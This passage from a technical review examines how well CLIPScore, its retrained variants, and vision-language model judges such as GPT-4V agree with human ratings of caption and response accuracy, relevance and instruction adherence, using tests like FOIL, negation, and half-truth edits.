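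CLIPScore can still rank the remaining captions to some extent. On Flickr8K-Expert, every metric that went beyond word overlap had a tau of at least 42 among these captions. On three newer collections of rated captions, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, tau ranged from 17 to 34. Part of that drop comes from noise in the ratings, since even the average of the other raters predicted a single rating on Polaris with a tau of only 31. But removing the lowest-rated captions also put CLIPScore behind BLEU-1, a machine translation metric that counts words shared with the references, on all three collections, although it was ahead on the full collections. Adding references to CLIPScore recovered most or all of the difference.

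### Accuracy and coverage rated separately

An overall rating combines errors with omissions. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) separates them in a scheme called THumB, which rates precision and recall from 1 to 5. Precision is how accurate the caption's information is, which is close to factual accuracy as defined earlier. Recall is how much of the important content the caption covers. "There is something on something" might get 5 for precision and 1 for recall. If a caption calls an otter a dog, raters deduct points for precision, then correct the error before rating recall so that one mistake doesn't count twice.

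For each of 500 photos, four of the researchers rated five captions, one written by a person and four by captioning models. A second rater checked every score. The table shows the Pearson correlation between each of three metrics and the ratings.

| Metric | Precision | Recall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| CIDEr | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| RefCLIPScore | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

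CLIPScore's lead over CIDEr comes entirely from recall. On the machine captions alone, CLIPScore's correlation with precision was 0.18, the lowest of the eight metrics tested. These captions were mostly accurate, with average precision between 4.29 and 4.82, but the narrow range of scores can't fully explain the low correlation, because metrics that only compare text did better on the same captions. When Kasai and colleagues removed the image from RefCLIPScore and kept the comparison with references, the correlation with precision rose to 0.37 and the correlation with recall fell to 0.11.

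CLIPScore tracked how much of the image a caption covered better than it tracked whether the caption was true. This is the most damaging result in the human-rating studies for a user who wants to know whether a response is grounded, because a fully grounded response can leave a lot out. The result also supports Hessel and colleagues' recommendation to report CLIPScore together with a reference-based metric. They had found that such metrics, although weaker alone, explained some of the variation in human ratings that CLIPScore missed.

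THumB also found a much weaker separation between human and machine captions than CLIPScore's 96.4% result on Pascal-50S pairs would suggest. Raters gave the human captions an average overall score of 4.56 and those of the best model, VinVL-large, 4.25, but their CLIPScores were nearly identical, at 0.791 and 0.784. The machine captions in Pascal-50S came from much older systems, whose output was easier to distinguish from human captions using CLIPScore.

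### Captions that go beyond description

Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on image descriptions from Twitter. Its scores correlated with 2,800 human ratings at a tau of 48.4, compared with 25 for scoring the descriptions by length. The images included screenshots and memes, so CLIPScore is useful for more than ordinary photos.

CLIPScore did worse on news captions. Given pairs of machine-written captions for *New York Times* photos, it agreed with people 65% of the time, while METEOR, a word-overlap metric, agreed 93% of the time. The comparison favors METEOR because the raters chose the caption closer to the one the newspaper had printed. News captions can also include facts that the image doesn't show. For one photo of a room, CLIPScore preferred "The dining room at Elle Decor", while people preferred a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York. The photo came from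 a story about that group's house tour, which nobody could learn from the picture. A low score for such a caption is defensible as a measure of groundedness, but not of how well the caption suits the article.

The last case was captions written in a given mood, such as dramatic or sympathetic. People found these more engaging than plain descriptions 65% of the time, but CLIPScore was higher for the plain description 80% of the time. When both captions were expressive, CLIPScore was higher for the one people found more engaging 57% of the time, no better than choosing by length.

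### Newer captions and newer ratings

In *VCRScore* (2024), Ruiz, Ramírez and Moctezuma collected ratings for 600 captions of 100 COCO photos, including captions from newer models such as BLIP-2. Four people rated every caption twice, three months apart. CLIPScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the average ratings. VCRScore, a metric the researchers trained on human ratings using several encoders and object detectors, reached 0.65.

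On a larger test set drawn from four older collections, the figures were 0.65 and 0.74, although the researchers had removed captions rated zero. These higher figures deserve little weight, because a grammar model given the caption but no image or references reached 0.71 on the same data, above CLIPScore's 0.65. This is possibly because the collections differ in writing style and typical rating, so a metric can do well by detecting which collection a caption came from. When Ruiz and colleagues looked at one captioning model at a time in their own data, VCRScore's correlation averaged only 0.45, the highest of any metric they tested.

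All these captions are short, but current VLMs write paragraphs. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,522 human votes on pairs of long descriptions written by 14 models and by people. The researchers first tried ratings from 1 to 5, but the raters often disagreed because nearly every description covered the main content of the image. When raters chose between two descriptions instead, agreement was 78%. The researchers told them to consider precision and informativeness, penalize hallucinations strictly and ignore length, except that a much longer description should lose to a similar shorter one.

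Cheng and colleagues concluded that most metrics designed for short captions, including CLIPScore, "fail entirely" on this task. This fits the earlier evidence, since few of the descriptions are about the wrong thing, which is the easy error to detect, and the details that distinguish them may lie beyond CLIP's text limit. METEOR agreed with people fairly well on individual pairs but was systematically biased toward some models, so it ranked the models poorly.

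Adapting CLIP to long text can make it track human ratings of short captions less well. *SPECS* (2025) presents a CLIP-based score tuned for long, detailed captions and also tests it on short ones. For the correctness of COCO captions, its Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.38, compared with 0.64 for plain CLIP. On Flickr8K, the correlations were 0.12 for SPECS and 0.53 for plain CLIP. Someone scoring both one-line answers and full paragraphs would therefore need to use different metrics for each. None of these studies had people rate answers to questions about an image, so their correlations may not carry over to a chatbot's answers.

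### How much retraining helps

The best-known retrained variant is PAC-S, from Sarto, Barraco and colleagues (2023), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Image and Video Captioning Evaluation*. They kept most of CLIP fixed and trained only the last layer of each network on COCO, whose captions are cleaner than those on the web. They also generated a new caption for each image and a new image for each caption, and used these as additional matching pairs. The loss is

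L = L(real images, real captions) + 0.05 L(generated images, real captions) + 0.1 L(real images, generated captions)

where each term is a contrastive loss like CLIP's. PAC-S then uses the cosine in the same way as CLIPScore, with a multiplier of 2 instead of 2.5.

| Test | CLIPScore | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr8K-Expert (τ-c) | 51.2 | 54.3 |
| Flickr8K-CF (τ-b) | 34.4 | 36.0 |
| Composite (τ-c) | 53.8 | 55.7 |
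| Pascal-50S, one human caption wrong | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Pascal-50S, both human captions correct | 55.9% | 60.6% |

The improvement of almost five points on pairs of correct captions came where it was needed, but 60.6% is still not far above guessing. A better encoder helps about as much as this retraining. With a larger version of OpenCLIP, the ordinary CLIPScore formula reached 54.5 on Flickr8K-Expert without retraining, and Sarto and colleagues gained only 1.2 more points by retraining that encoder.

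The gains also depend on the test. Zhang and colleagues found that PAC-S++, the successor to PAC-S, was one of the best metrics that use neither human ratings nor a generative model when tested with a larger encoder on Composite and Flickr8K-Expert. But when they excluded the lowest-rated captions from Nebula, the standard versions of PAC-S and PAC-S++ ranked 29th and 30th out of 30 metrics.

Other metrics are trained directly on human ratings, and some of their published gains need checking. Zhang and colleagues found that 68% of the ratings in the Polaris test set also appeared in the Spica training set. Pearl, a metric trained on Spica, had a tau of 61.3 on Polaris. After the researchers removed the duplicates and retrained Pearl, its tau fell to 57.6 and its rank fell from first to 12th. A simple linear model that used fixed SigLIP vectors and reference captions matched or beat Pearl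 and two similar metrics on the three newer collections.

### From a correlation to a single response

A moderate correlation can still allow large errors on individual captions. The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of variation that a straight-line fit explains. In THumB, CLIPScore has a correlation of 0.17 with human ratings of precision, so it explains about 3% of the variation in those ratings. A single caption's CLIPScore therefore gives very little information about how accurate people would find the caption.

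A correlation also doesn't establish what score a caption needs to pass. In the data from Ruiz and colleagues, people gave BLIP-2's captions an average of 0.82 and those of an older model, ConvCap, 0.53. CLIPScore's averages were 0.76 and 0.72. A cutoff for rejecting captions as poor as ConvCap's would have to fall within that 0.04 gap, and individual scores vary around both averages. Choosing a cutoff requires labeled examples of the kind of response being checked, and the error rate at that cutoff is more useful than tau.

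Even a well-chosen cutoff would not identify what is wrong with a caption. *CapProbe* (2026), a benchmark for detailed captions, criticizes CLIPScore because a single number can't show which parts of a caption are right. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) likewise says a score alone is insufficient and cites work on finding the individual wrong words. In one Polaris example, a fluent caption mentions two women, but the photo shows a woman and a man. People rated the caption low, while the embedding-based metrics placed it near the top.

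## Tests of CLIP scores with one detail changed

A correlation with human ratings doesn't show which mistakes a score misses. To find out, researchers take an image and a true text, change one detail to make the text false, and score both versions against the image. The score passes if it is higher for the true version, so random guessing passes 50% of the time. For the dog photo, "The dog is lying on a red sofa" would have to score higher than "The dog is lying on a blue sofa." This is easier than checking a single response, because there is a true text to compare against and no need to choose a cutoff.

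### Swapped objects

CLIPScore does well when the false detail is an object that isn't in the picture. The FOIL dataset takes human captions of COCO photos and swaps one noun phrase for a plausible wrong one. Hessel and colleagues sampled one true and one false caption for each of 32,000 images, and CLIPScore was higher for the true caption 87.2% of the time. People score about 92% on a version of the task that doesn't pair the captions. CIDEr reached 82.5% with one reference caption and 90.6% with four.

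A larger encoder helps a little. Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Evaluating and Improving Factuality in Multimodal Abstractive Summarization*, repeated the test and got 90.1% with a larger version of CLIP and 86.8% with ViT-B/32. On BISON, a test that pairs one caption with two similar photos, the larger version picked the right photo 86.0% of the time and ViT-B/32 did so 83.9% of the time.

The result seems to carry over from these artificial mistakes to objects that VLMs hallucinate on their own. Deng, Chen and Hooi (2024), in *Seeing is Believing*, had three VLMs describe 1,000 photos from each of two datasets. They counted a sentence as hallucinated if it named an object missing from the dataset's annotations. CLIP's cosine similarity generally separated hallucinated sentences from accurate ones better than the probability the VLM had assigned to the sentence. The advantage was clearest late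 in a description, where hallucinations were most common.

Deng and colleagues then used the cosine to guide the writing, a method they call CLIP-guided decoding. The program keeps up to three partial descriptions. For each, the VLM writes three possible next sentences, and the program keeps the three resulting descriptions with the highest value of

F = (1 − α) × (average log-probability per token) + α × (average cosine between each sentence and the image)

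The paper sets α to 0.99, which gives nearly all the weight to the cosine, and computes the cosine with a SigLIP encoder. The table shows the effect on LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, when it describes COCO photos.

| | Ordinary decoding | CLIP-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with an invented object | 44.7% | 29.7% |
| Invented objects among all objects mentioned | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Real objects that the description covers | 81.3% | 79.0% |
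| Average length in words | 80 | 77 |
| Seconds per description | 3.8 | 19.1 |

The descriptions became only slightly shorter, so brevity was not the main reason the method worked. It also worked when the guide was the same CLIP encoder that LLaVA-1.5 uses to process images; 32.8% of descriptions then contained invented objects. But the counts cover only objects, so they don't reflect errors in color or position. On a broader set of questions about images, guided decoding did better than ordinary decoding in most categories but worse on spatial awareness.

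### False texts closer to the truth

Accuracy falls as the false text gets more similar to the true text. Wan and Bansal showed this with how-to articles from WikiHow. Each question has the photo for one step and four one-sentence summaries, only one of which is for that step, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Where the three wrong summaries come from | Larger CLIP | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
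| Random steps | 81.1% | 78.1% |
| Steps in the same category | 74.5% | 69.5% |
| Steps with similar images | 60.2% | 53.9% |

Even the hardest wrong summaries describe a different step rather than the same step with one detail changed. In a separate study by Wan and Bansal, workers judged whether summaries were faithful to the photo, and the larger encoder's score had a Pearson correlation of only 0.22 with their judgments.

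Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, compared captions that were much more alike, based on a real model's mistakes. They collected questions about photos that ALBEF, an earlier vision-language model, had answered wrongly. A language model turned each question into two captions, one with ALBEF's answer and one with the human answer. CLIPScore failed to score the true caption higher in 46.3% of the 38,383 pairs, and PAC-S, the retrained variant, failed in 46.8%. People failed on 15.4% of a sample of 2,000 pairs.

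Some of the labels are wrong, but this hardly changes the result. An expert checked 100 of ALBEF's answers that were labeled wrong and found that 10 were right. If CLIPScore picked the human answer in half of the pairs with mislabeled answers, its accuracy on the remaining pairs would still be only about 54%.

The gap between 54% and FOIL's 87% probably exists because the two tests involve different kinds of mistakes. A swapped noun in FOIL names something absent from the picture, while a VLM's wrong answer often names something found elsewhere in it. In Ahmadi and Agrawal's example, a model asked about the color of a person's yellow pants answers "red" because there is a red car nearby. A score that treats the caption as a bag of words is unlikely to penalize that answer, since the picture does contain something red.

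They tested the idea on 23,841 questions about colors, times, numbers and brands, filling the answer slot in four ways. All their averages in this section are CLIPScores that they rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Answer in the caption | Average score |
|---|---|
| Name of an object in the image | 0.526 |
| True answer | 0.501 |
| Plausible wrong answer | 0.474 |
| Random answer | 0.458 |

For one photo with a giraffe in it, the nonsense sentence "The color of the grass is giraffe" scored 0.736, while the true sentence "The color of the grass is brown" scored 0.405.

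### False additions

Hallucinations often add a false detail to an otherwise correct answer. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this case by adding one false detail to a short true description, such as adding "away from the log" to "elephants" when the elephants are near the log. The false detail should lower the score. On 509 comparisons that the researchers checked by hand, CLIP scored the short true description higher only 34.0% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 40.2% when the addition was a false object or attribute and 27.8% when it was a false relation. The overall figure was 28.6% when a different language model wrote the false details, and 36.1% on photos from another dataset.

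CLIP scores may be less reliable on false relations because the captions also name things that are in the image. In the elephant example, the image does contain a log, so naming it may raise the score, while the false "away from" lowers it only a little. Ahmadi and Agrawal found a similar effect with true captions, whose average score rose from 0.449 when they named one object in the photo to 0.512 for two and 0.561 for three.

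This is a problem when CLIPScore is used to compare responses of different lengths. A response that describes the dog and adds a grey cat could easily outscore one that describes only the dog. CLIP-guided decoding largely avoids the problem, because it compares candidates with the same number of sentences and averages the cosines.

### Word order, relations and counts

Winoground is the best-known test of word order. Each item has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, and each caption is true of one image. Tran and Rossetto (2025) report in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* that CLIP-style models do only slightly better than chance. ARO, another benchmark, pairs one image with a true caption and a version of that caption with its parts swapped or reordered.

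Ahmadi and Agrawal shuffled the words of 214,354 true captions. CLIPScore did not score the original higher than the shuffled version in 34.3% of cases. For UMIC, a metric built on a different vision-language model, the figure was 9.2%, so not all metrics that work without references share this weakness to the same degree. Word order also affected CLIPScore less than content did. Shuffled sentences naming three objects averaged 0.540, while correct sentences naming one averaged 0.449.

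The half-truth result is among the newest evidence on spatial relations, though the relations tested also include actions such as riding. It is consistent with the near-chance accuracy that Kamath and colleagues measured for OpenCLIP on purely spatial questions. CLIP-guided decoding also did poorly on spatial questions, which Deng and colleagues attribute to CLIP's weakness with relations.

Counting is less clear. Kamath and colleagues found OpenCLIP well above chance, while Ahmadi and Agrawal found that captions with a wrong count scored slightly higher on average than captions with a right one. They broke their results down by type of question:

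| Question | Caption with right answer | Caption with wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| What animal | 0.544 | 0.436 |
| What sport | 0.584 | 0.480 |
| What color | 0.466 | 0.454 |
| How many | 0.468 | 0.475 |
| What time | 0.405 | 0.469 |

The right and wrong answers in this table belong to different photos. A model probably miscounts more often in crowded scenes, and those scenes may score differently whether or not the count is right, so the small reversal for counts is weak evidence. The large gaps for animals and sports are harder to explain by differences between the photos, and they are consistent with the FOIL result.

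### Negation

Ahmadi and Agrawal also turned 80,530 yes-or-no questions into pairs of a true caption and its negation. CLIPScore was higher for the false caption 41.4% of the time, and the average scores for true and false captions differed by only 0.007. CLIPScore did better than OpenCLIP did in the test by Kamath and colleagues because only some of the true captions contained "not".

In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) tested whether CLIP's text encoder represents negation. They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions and trained a linear classifier to tell the negated captions from the originals. At the fourth layer, the classifier was at least 99% accurate for all three versions of CLIP they tested. However, it may only have learned to detect words like "no" and "without", since it didn't have to identify what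 was missing from the scene.

The classifier's weights give a direction in the encoder's internal space, and Sammani and colleagues pushed negated queries along it. At each layer, they replaced the text's internal vector h with

(1 − α) h + α |h| w

where w is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is 0.13. The factor |h| keeps the two terms at a comparable size. They then searched 25,000 photos with 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier. A VLM checked whether the top photo showed the right scene without the negated object. The share that passed rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, with no retraining of CLIP. So the encoder does retain some usable information about negation, but even with the push, nearly half of the top results were wrong.

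Negation matters in medicine because reports often state that a condition is absent. *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* (Vu and Sheshappanavar, 2025) tested CheXagent, a model for chest X-rays, on pleural effusion, a buildup of fluid around the lungs. The test used 99 prompts and 70 X-rays, half with the condition. When a prompt specified no effusion, the model often returned X-rays that showed it. Ordinary contrastive retraining of the text encoder improved accuracy on negated and composite prompts by about 10%. Retraining that paired each example with an opposite prompt and an opposite image improved it by nearly 15%. Both retrained versions got slightly worse at prompts without negation. The study shows that the failure occurs in a medical model, but it covers only one condition and 70 images, so it can't establish how common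 the failure is.

### Changes that should make no difference

A good score should also stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Tran and Rossetto made small changes to 190 search queries and compared how seven CLIP-type models ranked about a million video frames before and after. Their instability measure is 0 if the ranking stays the same and approaches 1 as the overlap between the two rankings disappears, with more weight on the top of the list. Across the models, baseline instability was 0.568.

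Paraphrases and synonyms changed the rankings most. Reducing a query to its nouns or keywords also had a large effect, bigger than shuffling its words. Typing errors and punctuation changes had less effect, but even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed the results. These trivial edits caused the largest changes relative to how far they moved the text's vector. The most stable models included one trained to resist character-level errors and one that uses a large language model as its text encoder, though both were still affected.

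These figures probably exaggerate the problem for CLIPScore. Among a million frames, many have almost the same score, so a tiny shift can reorder them. Scoring one response against one image doesn't involve ranking so many near-ties. But the differences CLIPScore needs to detect are also tiny, such as the 0.007 gap for negation. Rewording a response without changing its claim could change the score by more than a false detail would.

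### Altered captions that give themselves away

Shuffling or swapping words in a caption often produces a sentence that nobody would write, so a model can reject it without using the image. SugarCrepe, a 2023 benchmark, criticizes earlier tests for this flaw and aims for more natural false captions. Ahmadi and Agrawal cite this criticism as a reason to use a model's own wrong answers, which are usually plausible.

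The criticism mostly applies to good results, because an obvious giveaway could inflate a high accuracy but can't explain why CLIPScore is near chance on other tests. CLIPScore also seems to make little use of such giveaways, since it misses a third of shuffled captions, which anyone could spot without the photo. FOIL's 87.2% could be somewhat inflated. But the sentences in the study by Deng and colleagues came from VLMs and were presumably fluent, and CLIP still helped to find the invented objects. The criticism doesn't apply to Winoground, because every caption in it is true of one of the two images.

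In the half-truth test, the false text is always longer, so a rule that always picks the shorter text would score 100%. SugarCrepe's criticism doesn't cover this flaw. CLIP's 34.0% can't come from such a rule, but a retrained encoder's high score could. Kargi and colleagues therefore also added a true detail to each description and checked whether the score rose for the true addition and fell for the false one. Ordering the three texts at random would produce this result 17% of the time. Their own retrained encoder, CS-CLIP, produced it 58.2% of the time on the main test set, so it isn't just favoring short texts.

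### Encoders retrained on altered captions

If CLIP ignores details because its training batches rarely contain slightly wrong captions, adding such captions could help. NegCLIP, which was introduced with ARO, is trained on COCO captions and copies of them with the words reordered. CS-CLIP adds a second loss for parts of captions. A language model splits each caption into phrases such as "brown horse" and "horse near barn" and writes a false version of each, such as "white horse". The loss trains the model to score the image higher with the true phrase than with the false one. Both models still score an image and a caption by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so either could replace CLIP in CLIPScore.

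Kargi and colleagues compared the three encoders, all of the ViT-B/32 size:

| Test | CLIP | NegCLIP | CS-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-truths, COCO photos | 34.0% | 53.8% | 76.4% |
| Same, false details from another language model | 28.6% | 45.2% | 67.2% |
| Half-truths, photos from another dataset | 36.1% | 55.3% | 66.2% |
| Average of 16 tests of word order, attributes and relations | 52.0% | 55.3% | 57.8% |
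| Classifying images without further training | 63.6% | 58.2% | 59.9% |

CS-CLIP trained on COCO photos and on false phrases from the same language model that wrote the main test. Its accuracy drops by about 10 points when the test uses different photos or a different language model, but it remains far above CLIP's. The gain on 16 other tests, including ARO, SugarCrepe and Winoground, is only 5.8 points, so most of the improvement on half-truths does not carry over. Most of that improvement comes from training on the false phrases, since CS-CLIP's accuracy on half-truths fell from 76.4% to 47.7% without them. Both retrained encoders are also somewhat worse than CLIP at general image classification.

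Retraining CLIP to handle negation has generalized worse. *Not Just What's There* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested CoN-CLIP, an encoder trained on negated captions. It was right 99.7% of the time on held-out examples from its own dataset but only 25.7% on multiple-choice questions from another benchmark. NegCLIP scored 62.6% and 10.2% on the same tests. In the searches by Sammani and colleagues, CoN-CLIP returned pictures of a toilet for "A kitchen with no fridge". It found a suitable photo for 30.7% of the short queries, compared with 44.9% for the original CLIP.

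NegCLIP did better than CLIP in another experiment, which used longer queries, but possibly not because it handled negation better. CLIP's top photo showed the right scene for 47.2% of queries, and showed the right scene without the negated object for 40.3%. For NegCLIP, the figures were 62.0% and 53.1%. When the scene was right, the negated object was absent about 85% of the time with CLIP and 86% with NegCLIP, which suggests that NegCLIP was mainly better at finding the scene. On ten queries about unusual scenes, such as a book not made of paper, NegCLIP's top result was correct for five and CLIP's for six. This shows no benefit from retraining, though a difference of one query is too small to show harm.

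Xiao and colleagues leave CLIP as it is and change the score instead. Their add-on, CLIPGlasses, estimates which part of the text is negated and computes

score = (similarity to the whole text) − λ × (similarity to the negated part)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that a small network sets for each image and text. For "There is no cat in the picture", a photo with a cat would lose points for resembling "cat". CLIPGlasses kept almost all of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, with 53.3% compared with 53.9%, while CoN-CLIP fell to 51.0%. It also did better than CoN-CLIP on the multiple-choice questions, but still answered only 34.5% of them correctly.

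## How often vision-language judges agree with people

A VLM judge should be able to catch more mistakes than CLIPScore, because its language model receives information about every patch of the image along with the full text and the user's request. Researchers began testing VLM judges in late 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4V, so its results are mainly of historical interest, but many later studies use the same methods.

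### GPT-4V and CLIPScore on the same captions

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4V on 100 captioned images, half from COCO and half from a collection of web captions. They wrote a second caption for each image by changing or dropping one detail, such as a color, a number or the position of an object. Experts and GPT-4V rated both captions out of 100. GPT-4V saw the image but had no reference answer. The table shows how closely each automatic score followed the experts' ratings.

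| | True captions, Pearson | True captions, Spearman | Altered captions, Pearson | Altered captions, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| CLIPScore | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

None of CLIPScore's correlations differed significantly from zero. GPT-4V's lower correlation on true captions may be due to range restriction, since true captions probably received similar, high ratings. GPT-4V's scores also varied more than the experts'. The researchers attribute this to the model picking its words partly at random, so the same caption might get 80, 82 or 85.

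GPT-4V agreed with the experts on 95% of the images when it compared the two captions directly, and on 86% when the researchers compared the scores it gave each caption separately. One caption in each pair was usually wrong, so these figures mostly measure how often GPT-4V noticed the altered detail.

The same study also had GPT-4V judge generated images, and the results were much weaker. It covered 70 prompts with two images each, and a human expert could take several minutes to decide which image was better. GPT-4V agreed with people on 53% of the pairs when it compared the images directly and on 51% when it scored them. Guessing would give 33%. The two methods agreed with each other only 41% of the time.

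People and GPT-4V also graded three qualities of these images separately. On the better image of each pair, the Pearson correlation between their grades was 0.53 for relevance to the prompt, 0.45 for the accuracy of the objects and 0.25 for visual clarity, meaning sharpness and freedom from visible defects. On the worse image, the correlations were 0.65, 0.59 and 0.32. GPT-4V tended to give higher clarity scores than people did. It was therefore better at checking whether an image matched a text than at spotting flaws in the image, and judging groundedness depends on the first skill.

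### Scoring, comparing and ranking

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets that covered photos, charts, math problems, web pages and other material. Six VLMs wrote about 17,000 responses, and six of the researchers, who were told to ignore length, labeled them. The judges saw the image but had no reference answer.

| Judge | Scoring (Pearson) | Comparing, ties included | Comparing, ties excluded | Ranking (distance) |
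|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.49 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.30 | 50.9% | 61.5% | 0.43 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 0.18 | 46.0% | 64.8% | 0.50 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.17 | 43.8% | 64.4% | 0.49 |

The distance in the last column is the number of edits needed to turn the judge's ranking into the human one, divided by the length of the list. It is 0 when the rankings match. Swapping two neighbors in a list of four gives a distance of 0.5. By this measure, even GPT-4V often put responses in the wrong order.

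GPT-4V's accuracy at comparing responses was almost 14 points higher with ties excluded. Part of that gain comes from the higher accuracy of random guessing, which rises from about 33% to 50%. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4V scores 0.45 with ties and 0.55 without them.

Scoring was harder, partly because some judges used only a narrow part of the scale. Gemini and two open models, LLaVA and CogVLM, gave most responses a score of about 4 out of 5, and Gemini seldom gave a 1 or a 2. Such a judge would probably give the correct response about the dog and the blue-sofa response the same score. The researchers suspect that the models had seen too few negative judgments in training. GPT-4V's scores were spread more like the human raters' scores.

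Some judges also gave inconsistent scores. In six repeated runs, GPT-4V gave the same score more than half the time for 61% of the responses, but Gemini did so for only 5%. Both were more consistent when comparing responses, at 68% for GPT-4V and 55% for Gemini. Using a language model to lengthen answers without changing their meaning raised the average score by 0.6 points with GPT-4V and by 0.75 with Gemini.

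The judges' written analyses also contained hallucinations, most often when they ranked several responses at once. A judge could misread the image and then mark down a response for describing it correctly. The researchers added three reasoning steps before the verdict, covering the image, the instruction and the two together. This made hallucinations less common but also reduced agreement with people. On ten of the datasets, the correlation between GPT-4V's scores and people's fell from 0.56 to 0.30. Gemini's accuracy on comparisons with ties fell from 61% to 29%. The researchers suggest that a mistake in an early step carries over into the verdict.

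### Relevance

These studies mostly collected overall verdicts and did not test the three properties separately. The best evidence on visual relevance comes from a search task. In *Toward Automatic Relevance Judgment using Vision–Language Models for Image–Text Retrieval Evaluation*, Yang and Lin used 9,818 pairs, each made up of a Wikipedia section and an image that might illustrate it. Assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had labeled each image as not relevant, related or relevant. The models saw the text and the image but no reference answer, and rated the match from 1 to 100. Yang and Lin converted each model's ratings into the three labels, using cutoffs based on how that model's scores were distributed.

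The researchers first used the labels to rank 16 image search systems. The ranking based on GPT-4V's labels had a Kendall's tau of 0.40 with the human ranking, compared with 0.20 for CLIPScore. On a second measure of search quality, the taus were 0.50 and 0.33. Earlier research had found a tau of about 0.9 on that measure between rankings based on two sets of human labels.

On individual images, agreement was close to chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.08 for GPT-4V and −0.10 for CLIPScore. The published counts for GPT-4V show what this means:

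| Human label | GPT-4V: not relevant | GPT-4V: related | GPT-4V: relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not relevant | 2,716 | 2,570 | 657 |
| Related | 1,121 | 1,455 | 426 |
| Relevant | 227 | 376 | 227 |

GPT-4V and the assessors gave the same label to 4,398 of these 9,775 images, or 45%. Given how often each used each label, they would agree on 40% by chance, so kappa is (0.45 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.08. The assessors judged half of the images that GPT-4V labeled relevant to be not relevant. Some of this disagreement may come from the cutoffs, which force a fixed pattern on the scores. The task is also harder than deciding whether a response is about an image, because an image can match an article's topic without being a useful illustration for that section.

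The judges also favored search systems built on CLIP. With human labels, these systems scored about 11% lower than the others on average, but they scored 3.7 times as high with CLIPScore's labels and 1.9 times as high with GPT-4V's. Yang and Lin suggest that this is because LLaVA and GPT-4V process images with CLIP. LLaVA does, but OpenAI has not published GPT-4V's design. Before using a judge to compare models, it is worth checking whether the judge shares components with some of them.

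### Accuracy and relevancy scored separately

Liu and colleagues built GAVIE, a text-only judge that scores a response separately for accuracy and for relevancy to the instruction. They compared it with three experts, who rated the responses of six models from 1 to 4. The table shows GAVIE's average scores and those of the first expert.

| Model | Accuracy (0–10) | Relevancy (0–10) | First expert (1–4) |
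|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own model | 6.58 | 8.46 | 3.58 |
| InstructBLIP | 5.93 | 7.34 | 3.00 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 4.84 | 6.35 | 2.90 |
| LLaVA | 4.36 | 6.11 | 2.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4.14 | 5.81 | 2.61 |
| MMGPT | 0.91 | 1.79 | 1.90 |

The first expert ranked the models in the same order as GAVIE, and the other two at most swapped LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. But the experts gave only one overall rating per response, and GAVIE's two scores rank the models in the same order as each other. So the comparison can't show whether the accuracy score measures accuracy and the relevancy score measures instruction adherence, or whether both measure general quality.

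Another result raises doubt about whether GPT-4 scores relevancy separately from accuracy. Some of the test instructions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, while others gave a real object a false attribute. InstructBLIP's accuracy score was 5.50 on the first kind and 2.18 on the second, and its relevancy score also fell, from 7.22 to 2.73. The model may have followed the second kind of instruction less well, or GPT-4 may have lowered the relevancy score because the answer was inaccurate. Separate human ratings of accuracy and relevancy would settle this.

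Liu and colleagues also ran GAVIE five times on each instruction. The standard deviation of the accuracy score was between 0.65 and 2.46 points, depending on the model. They say that repeated scores for a response always stayed within the same grade of the rubric, such as 6 to 8 for minor errors. Scores in that range can't have a standard deviation much above 1. The larger figures probably also include differences between instructions, so it is unclear how much a single response's score varies between runs.

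### Instruction adherence

A judge may need different criteria for each request. In *MLLM-Bench*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote one to three criteria for each of 420 questions about images. Their judge, GPT-4 Turbo, received the image, the question, the criteria and two answers, then picked the better answer or marked the pair as undecided. Four students faced the same choice for 252 items. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with their majority vote 88.0% of the time with the criteria and 82.8% without them.

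The criteria often contain the answer, so judging with them is close to reference-guided scoring. For a photo of a mushroom, the criteria require the response to name the species and say that it is not edible. For a photo of a woman standing between two very tall basketball players, they put her height between 165 and 175 cm. One model answered "around 3 feet" and another "around 5 feet or less". GPT-4 Turbo chose the second answer because it was closer, although it doesn't meet the criterion either.

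One answer in every pair came from LLaVA-1.5-13B. Some of the other models in the benchmark were far stronger or weaker, so many of the choices may have been easy. The students also chose whichever answer was better overall, so the 88% covers accuracy and general quality as well as adherence.

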